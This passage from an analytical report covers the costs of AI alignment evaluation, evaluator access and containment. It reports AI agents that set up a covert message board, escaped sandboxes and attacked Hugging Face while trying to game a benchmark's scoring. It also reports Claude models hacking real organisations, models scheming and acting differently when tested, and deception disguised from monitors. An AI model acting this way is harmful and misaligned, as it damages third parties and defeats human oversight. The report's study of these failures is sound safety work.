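Chen and colleagues largely accept this limit. They say their results apply to problems that testers can measure with public benchmarks or automated audits, and may not extend to open-ended research. They chose measurable failures partly so that they could check whether a fix had worked with a benchmark rather than rely on fallible human judgement. Anthropic likewise calls the April problem unusually well suited to automation, and says most alignment problems are much less neat.

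Even when a problem is measurable, fixing it can have side effects that the main score does not capture. In the search on the 32-billion-parameter model, the top version scored 48 for closing the safety gap, against 22 for the eventual winner, partly by refusing more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had expected this and added a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections, but a side effect that nobody had expected would have passed.

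Anthropic hopes the April research could eventually help with the harder problems. If agents found a method of learning from weak supervision that worked across many fields, researchers could use it to train other agents to judge work that has no clear score. The coding and production results suggest that such a method is still some way off.

Cost also limits this approach. The agents could try about 160 methods per failure because training took half an hour and the tests were short. Chen and colleagues expect some serious failures to appear only during work that lasts for days. Testing one method with 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens would cost $50,000, as calculated earlier, so testing 160 methods would cost $8 million per failure. Rare failures are also expensive to test for. Using 3,000 clean runs to show that a behaviour occurs less than 0.1% of the time would cost $6,000 per method at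 $2 a run, or $960,000 for 160 methods. The agents themselves cost $4 an hour, which would add little to either total.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which methods will work, so that agents run only the most promising long experiments. The predictions would need checking against the results of some long experiments.

### The share of company compute that goes to alignment

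The August study was small by an AI company's standards. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that about 30,000 AI agents do research and engineering work inside Anthropic at any time. That many agents would accumulate 2,400 agent-hours, the total for the study's ten main searches, in less than five minutes.

Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about 10% of this paid for the final training of models that OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. The estimate does not include a separate figure for alignment research.

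In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on the alignment of AI systems more capable than people. That amount would have become a much smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more chips. In May 2024 Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said the team had been struggling for computing power. Fortune reported later that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic and co-wrote the April study.

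Anthropic gave a newer figure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12%. Scripps News reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, but it probably merged the two figures, since EconoTimes reports them for separate activities.

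The 6% is a company's own estimate for a single week. Safety work can include more than alignment, such as preventing misuse, so the share for alignment alone may be lower.

Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. If half of that went on research and development, which is only an assumption, even 6% of that half would be about $1.2 billion a year, more than ten times the UK AI Security Institute's basic budget of £60 million.

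Outsiders cannot yet check the share of compute a company reports for safety, and that share depends on what the company counts as safety. If OpenAI counted its new monitoring, for example, its share would rise without any additional alignment research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload so that auditors can check the published shares. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to mislead the auditors. If that means six percentage points of total compute, the possible error would be at least as large as the whole share Anthropic reports for safety.

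## Outside evaluators and their access to unreleased models: Apollo Research and METR

Outside evaluators can repeat some of Anthropic's experiments on public models, but only a developer can give them access to an unreleased one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, and METR have both tested models before release. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and METR also bears the cost of comparing models with skilled people.

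### Apollo's study with OpenAI

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training can stop a model from scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. Aims are hard to observe, so the researchers counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the study, reports problematic behaviour of this kind in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

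The researchers then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules and reason about them before acting, a method OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. The first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations, share its reasoning with people, and refuse tasks it cannot do within the rules.

The tests comprised 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these using different methods from those used in training, so a good result would not simply reflect practice on similar cases. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction.

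Training that makes a behaviour rarer also makes its rate more expensive to measure. To keep the standard error within a fifth of the rate, a tester needs about 170 runs when the rate is 13% and about 6,200 when it is 0.4%. At $2 a run, that raises the cost from $340 to $12,400.

Part of the improvement may come from models recognising the tests, a more serious doubt that extra runs would not settle. The trained models had also become more aware that they were being tested. To see whether this mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added such thoughts. OpenAI found that ordinary training for capability raises this awareness too.

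OpenAI also tried the trained model on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller improvement. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because the methods differ, and it does not fully understand the gap. If test recognition explained some of the larger reduction, one would expect a gap in this direction.

OpenAI led most of the model training and provided most of the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments, and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Apollo also had to read the models' hidden reasoning, so OpenAI gave it rate-limited access to the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for the length of the project.

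Without OpenAI's help, Apollo could probably have measured roughly the 13% on the public version of o3, but not the 0.4%, because only OpenAI could retrain the model. Apollo would also have struggled to show that suspicion of a test changed the model's behaviour, since that experiment required reading the model's hidden reasoning and making the model continue from an edited version of it.

### Levels of access

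The table lists five levels of access to a model, which are not strictly ordered. For example, anyone can download the weights of some public models, while an evaluator with pre-release access to a commercial model may never see its reasoning.

| Access | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Testing a released model with its safeguards on | Finding a fault before release |
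| Pre-release interface | Testing a model, or several checkpoints, before the public can use it | Telling a deliberate act from a mistake with much confidence |
| Visible reasoning | Checking whether a model planned to deceive or suspected a test | Detecting plans that the model does not write down |
| Weights | Examining internal computations and retraining the model | Finding out what the developer's own training rewarded |
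| Training | Comparing checkpoints, inspecting rewards and testing a changed training method | Judging whether staff and monitors would catch a fault in practice |

Developers often give outside evaluators a mixture of model versions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the final candidates for release. It also gave them "helpful-only" models, which have no filters and aren't trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers can use these to find out what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. Alignment testers also need the intended release version, since safety training is supposed to change how a model behaves.

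The work in the last row of the table requires access to documents and people, and it uses few tokens but a lot of expert time. To review part of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

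METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results in public reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first such exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", which would run without the company's permission or control. METR thought the agents lacked the means to make these deployments hard to shut down. It could hardly have assessed the companies' internal agents through a public interface.

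### Days of testing through a shared interface

Pre-release access is less useful if it is short or slow. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some testers had days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. Researchers often had to share one rate-limited interface with other testers and soon reached its limit.

A rate limit can stop a programme that has plenty of money. Take the worked example from the start of this report, but with only one unreleased model:

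10 behaviours × 30 scenarios × 4 variants × 8 repeats = 9,600 runs

In the estimate for a Petri audit, the target used 240,000 tokens a run, so 9,600 runs would take 2.3 billion. If the interface accepts an assumed 1 million tokens a minute, one tester would need 38 hours. Four testers each running the full audit and sharing the limit equally would need 6.4 days, so none would finish in a five-day window, even without crashes or mistakes.

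The limit is a much bigger obstacle for long runs. A thousand runs of 50 million tokens, the UK institute's maximum on its cyber tasks, would take one tester 35 days, or 139 days each if four testers shared the limit. These figures assume that the limit counts repeated text. If it does, an evaluator with the full $50,000 for such a test could not spend it all before the release.

Before access begins, evaluators can write the scenarios, build the scaffold and check the judge on public models, which leaves only the runs for the access period. They can also save time by cutting the number of repeats, though this widens the error bars. They cannot prepare for a surprising result that needs a new experiment on the last day.

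Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought the short windows, limited interfaces and expensive benchmarks all resulted from access being voluntary. Because companies choose whether to share their private models, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side." Even without a threat, an evaluator that expects to ask for access again in three months has a reason to accept a bad testing window or soften its wording.

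Besides compute and access, evaluators may have to pay for test material. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before the first run.

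### What METR's comparisons with people cost

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Both this and the 80% version that the UK institute uses require data on how long the tasks take people. The horizon measures capability, but human baselines are also useful in alignment testing, for instance to show that a task is possible without cheating.

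METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally work with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and try to finish as quickly as possible. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For three successful attempts of 8, 10 and 27 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product, or 12.9 hours, while the ordinary average is 15.

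METR thinks these times probably overstate what an expert would need, because people paid to do test tasks have less context than professionals doing similar work in their own jobs. The times could also be too low for hard tasks. If only the quickest or most able people finish a task, averaging the successful attempts understates how long a typical skilled worker would need.

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for 6 of the 14 long tasks in the earlier set, but for only 5 of the 31 in the new one, and it relied on estimates for the other 26.

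A rough estimate of the work needed to fill the gap is:

Hours = tasks × successful attempts per task × hours per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a task takes 12 hours on average, METR wants three successful attempts at each task, half of all attempts succeed, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones. Then the 26 tasks need 26 × 3 × 12 / 0.5 = 1,872 hours, nearly a year of one person's work. The table shows how much the total changes with these assumptions, at $100 an hour.

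| Hours per attempt | Successes per task | Share that succeed | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | All | 208 | $20,800 |
| 12 | 3 | Half | 1,872 | $187,200 |
| 24 | 5 | Half | 6,240 | $624,000 |

The cost excludes recruiting people, designing the tasks and checking the work. Even the middle row would give imprecise times. If individual times typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the mean of three successes is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. Twelve successes per task would reduce this to about 1.2, but would cost four times as much.

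Pay also affects the times. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses an alternative horizon based on where the performance of models and people intersects. The figure in the title, about 840,000 years, is a sign that Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's human baselines. METR has admitted that the people who set those baselines had weak incentives. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation would give 35.9 minutes. METR uses a different method, so this does not refute its published figures, but it is a good argument for spending more on human baselines.

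Running a model on long tasks is much cheaper than timing people on them. Six attempts at each of the 31 tasks, at up to $50 an attempt, would cost at most $9,300, about a twentieth of the middle estimate for collecting human times. METR would pay for the human times only once and could reuse them for every later model, as long as the tasks remain difficult enough.

That may not be long, because METR warned in January that its new set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do, and said it was prioritising harder ones. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. On the same tasks, model horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that rate continued for a year and METR lengthened its tasks to match, each would take people about 17 times as long. Timing people on 26 such tasks would require about 32,000 hours and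 $3.2 million. An organisation in this position would probably have to rely on expert estimates for most long tasks, or on very few attempts.

Maintaining existing tasks also takes skilled staff time. For the January version, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily score well without doing the work.

### Who pays the evaluators

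METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but according to its *Featured Research*, it accepts free access and tokens from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. METR produced 12 of the 15 model evaluation reports listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* in partnership with developers. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could study without the companies' involvement because the weights are public.

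Free tokens save METR money, but refusing payment does more for its independence. If a developer stopped providing tokens, METR would have to pay perhaps tens of thousands of dollars per model, whereas a developer that paid METR's salaries could threaten the whole organisation. Neither policy solves the problem Chan raised, because a developer could still refuse access.

Apollo has had to seek funding from several sources. In an early account of its work, Apollo Research reported that the UK AI Security Institute had hired it to develop tests for deception. At the end of 2024, Apollo had hired five more full-time staff in six months but was still seeking long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year from philanthropic funders (Apollo Research, 2024). Its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

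Placing staff inside developers makes this problem worse. A team of six working for four months is equivalent to one person working for two years, which costs $400,000 at the salary assumed in this report. That is ten times the computing bill for the Princeton leaderboard. Permanent teams of six at five developers would cost $6 million a year, more than half of the US government's annual budget for CAISI.

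Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, also says the evaluators need a viable business model and asks who will pay for their work. His comments appear in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report.

Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also reports an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, however competent its staff. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which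 avoids the conflict of interest but leaves the non-profits to find the money.

### Why developers limit access, and what they pledged

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access to weights or training code also adds an account that someone could steal or misuse.

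Confidentiality can also protect a developer from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell when it is being used for that purpose. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's testers worked under non-disclosure agreements before release and needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period. They could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but those findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

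Apollo Research argues that such tests come too late in any case. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that testing the final checkpoint could not have revealed the events behind that summer's attack on Hugging Face, because they happened much earlier in development. A model could try to corrupt its successor while only the company's staff are using it. Many risks also depend on whether the company's monitors cover all its agents and how it responds to an alarm, and testing the model shows neither. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has said that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

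On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Later that month, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to Tom's Guide, this oversight was voluntary and the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see.

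### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of outside evaluator at Anthropic. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR had reached the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic's staff may speak to the METR team as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged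 information and the architecture of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a considerable improvement on the non-disclosure agreements of 2025, because readers at least learn that something is missing and whether METR objected.

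Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's team needs Anthropic's permission to work there.

### OpenAI's pilots and the dispute with Apollo

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four evaluators:

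- Apollo would examine whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.
- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and intended to test OpenAI's monitors as well.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, would review the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations.
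- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, would help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that Goodfire's assignment resembles contract work more than an audit because its reports are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

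Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. From early December, Transluce staff would have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only. They could read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations and a large number of old transcripts. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff involved and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI pays for the compute.

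Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Apollo is right that the most serious risks may arise before release, the public report will omit some of the most important evidence. OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, and Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research negotiated more time for the work described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announced a team of six for four months. The team had four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. Answering the first requires seeing the rewards a model received and comparing its training checkpoints, access that Apollo lacked in most of its earlier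 work.

OpenAI could withhold information on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property, but agreed not to hide data merely because they were unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chose which employees Apollo could interview, though Apollo could suggest names. Mowshowitz quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

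Such interviews may be less frank than the agreements assume. That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, an evaluator who relies on conversations with staff would have to take that into account.

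By early December, the Apollo pilot was in trouble. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale, another group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

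The two sides may partly be describing different stages. OpenAI's announcement describes access only for the first of two stages, which concerns training. Even so, it mentions selected models and checkpoints in the plural. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could at best answer part of its first question and would have no direct evidence about internal use. It would have committed staff time worth $400,000, on the assumption above, to an assessment that the developer could narrow after agreeing to it.

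Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the stronger of the two on paper, but it was less than two months old by then. Neither had yet been tested in the hardest case, where an evaluator wants to publish a finding that could delay an important release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

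Legislation could stop developers from choosing whether to admit an evaluator. Amodei's second essay, which Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* in early December, sets out five elements that he thinks AI legislation needs. A legal duty to accept an audit would resolve Chan's complaint only if it also specified the audit's scope. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering a few days on a shared interface, or access to one part of one model's training.

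## Containing and monitoring evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident

An evaluator with access to an unreleased model also has to keep it from doing harm during the tests. OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was an alignment failure, although the test was meant to measure capability.

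OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a given software flaw to obtain hidden data. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days.

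The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents discovered they could use it to leave notes for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents did so between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Some also reached the internet through the same service. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents obtained production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories.

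Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a way to work out the hidden data without exploiting the flaw, and this method would have earned them a perfect score. But they wrongly expected the scoring program to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

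Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted one. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the message board. This is direct evidence that short runs can miss misbehaviour that appears late, a concern raised earlier about the UK institute's token budgets.

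### Nine days to make the connection

On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Its security tools had raised alarms well before that. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

After an outage on 4 July, a second investigation found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how much the agents were communicating. On 8 July, agents had internet access again.

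Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The investigation that connected OpenAI to the incident did not begin until another internal alert on 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to act on several warnings. More alerts would have helped little unless somebody had clear instructions to stop the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging the system with hindsight, and the staff who received the June alert let the run continue.

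### How three people investigated 1,300 transcripts

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 30 July and 16 August. They had access to the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free model use.

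They had planned to stay for two days. The first set of about 285 transcripts contained only around 30% of the relevant activity, so a report based on the first visit alone would have missed most of what happened. They received a nearly complete set on their third visit.

OpenAI had locked away the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators could not question it or rerun the scenario. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective and how well the company had responded. According to The Decoder, METR thinks an investigation that also covered root causes could take weeks or months.

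Salaries usually cost more than tokens, but in this investigation the reverse was true. If the three investigators worked full time for the four weeks until publication, their 480 hours would cost $48,000 at this report's rate of $100 an hour. The tokens cost more than eight times as much, and a non-profit without free credits would have struggled to pay for them.

### What it costs to read everything

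A person would need about 1,170 hours to read 70,000 messages and files at one minute each. That is 29 forty-hour weeks and would cost $117,000 at $100 an hour. One minute is probably too little, because many messages were abbreviated and made sense only to someone who knew what the agent had been doing.

A model could do a first reading for a few hundred dollars. If it reads 1,000 tokens per item, including instructions and some context, and writes a 100-token note, reading would cost $350 and writing $175 at the $5 and $25 per million tokens assumed earlier for a judge model. Long files would raise the cost.

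The transcripts are a much larger job. Many ran to millions of tokens each, and OpenAI did not allow exact figures to appear. If the average was 5 million, the full set contained 6.5 billion tokens:

- A person reading at the speed assumed for the Petri audits would need 250 hours per transcript, or about 160 working years for all of them, at a cost of $32.5 million.
- A model would cost $25 per transcript, or $32,500 for one pass through the set.

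Wijk and colleagues made twelve such passes, each looking for a different behaviour. Twelve full passes would cost $390,000 at these prices, close to what they spent. The match is partly coincidence, since they also used the credits for other analysis and some early passes covered fewer transcripts.

Speed mattered as well as money. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, and at the higher limit one pass takes about 16 minutes. The same pass would take four and a half days at 1 million tokens a minute, the rate assumed for evaluators sharing a pre-release interface.

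People still had to check the results, because the reader models made serious mistakes. One missed a large part of the data behind a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The readers' summaries also tended to reflect the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the reader's summary did not make the deception clear.

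An early search for deception missed agents that had disguised the commands they ran. A later search found at least 96 cases but still missed some. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

People can check a random sample of the items the model classified as harmless, as with the monitors of Anthropic's automated researchers. Checking 300 items costs $5,000 at ten minutes each, which includes time to read the context. But even if all 300 are harmless, the upper bound on the share of missed items is 1%, or 700 out of 70,000. Lowering that bound to 70 items would take 3,000 checks and cost $50,000, and the checks could still easily miss a single decisive message.

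### Two other failures of containment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so its records had been available for months before anyone examined them properly.

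These agents could reach the internet without escaping their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left its connection open. Irregular, the security company that worked with the UK institute on token budgets, owned the environment. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access and was in a simulation.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 concluded, despite these signs, that it was still in a simulation and published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. There were only six runs, so they provide little evidence about which model is safest.

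The UK AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 live internet access for a cyber test, with the usual safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the model did not escape its sandbox and that the institute found no resulting harm.

A stronger sandbox might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would have made no difference in the UK test, where the connection was part of the design. In Irregular's environment, somebody needed to check that the connection was closed. Live monitoring could have helped in all three cases.

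### How the cost of monitoring grows

A rough formula for the cost is:

Monitoring cost = runs × share monitored × (tokens read per run × price per token + false alarms per run × cost of reviewing one) + staff on call

Genuine alarms also need reviewing, but they are too rare to affect the total much. Anthropic's review covered six bad runs and 141,000 harmless ones. A monitor that caught all six and also flagged 1% of the harmless runs would raise 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real case. At ten minutes each and $100 an hour, reviewing the false alarms would take 235 hours and cost $23,500.

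The table adds the cost of the monitor's reading, based on an assumed transcript of 100,000 tokens and a price of $5 per million tokens. For live monitoring, the assumed run has 100 steps, and the monitor reads 20,000 tokens of recent activity before allowing each step.

| Monitoring of 141,006 runs | Model reading | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, afterwards | $70,500 | $23,500 | $94,000 |
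| A random tenth of runs, afterwards | $7,050 | $2,350 | $9,400 |
| Every run, with transcripts twice as long | $141,000 | $23,500 | $164,500 |
| Every run, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% | $70,500 | $2,350 | $72,850 |
| Every run, live at each step | $1,410,000 | $23,500 | $1,433,500 |

Reviewing a sample of runs takes few resources but is unsuitable for finding rare events. A random tenth of the runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad runs, and a 0.3% chance of including at least one from each of the three incidents. Until July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations live.

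Live monitoring costs the most because the monitor rereads recent activity at every step. A programme can reduce the cost with a cheaper model, discounts for repeated text, or a simple filter that calls the expensive model only when something looks wrong. OpenAI's own figure of about 20% extra compute for its summer monitoring suggests that such savings are possible.

The salaries are harder to reduce. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on call at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or five to allow for holidays and illness. At $200,000 each, five people cost $1 million a year, regardless of how many runs the programme has.

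False alarms are also more disruptive during a run. The 1,410 in the example, spread over a year, would come to about four a day. Stopping an experiment with 10,000 agents for half an hour delays 5,000 agent-hours of work. Staff who face repeated interruptions may start to assume that alarms are false. In its checks on training tasks, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which left faulty tasks in use for too long.

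### What the developers gave up

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, and external ones had resumed by the end of August under new rules. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

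Its new evaluation monitor checks for attempts to escape the test environment or use an unexpected internet connection. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. The record of an alignment test therefore contains the attempt but not what the model would have done next.

Anthropic had also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. This began in April, though it is sometimes reported alongside the response to the incidents. At $200,000 a year each, 150 engineers would cost $2.5 million a month. Three months of their work would cost $7.5 million, three quarters of what the US government's CAISI receives in a year. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so the effort missed the weakness that mattered in July.

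OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and, by 23 July, had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. Two days later it ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. The main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also rebuilt the compromised computer cluster and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It has not published the cost of these measures.

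OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. If the team cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, it has to pause the activity. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody stopped it.

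Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's technical report from a week earlier says that staff decide whether to pause. The report adds that OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations when nobody responds.

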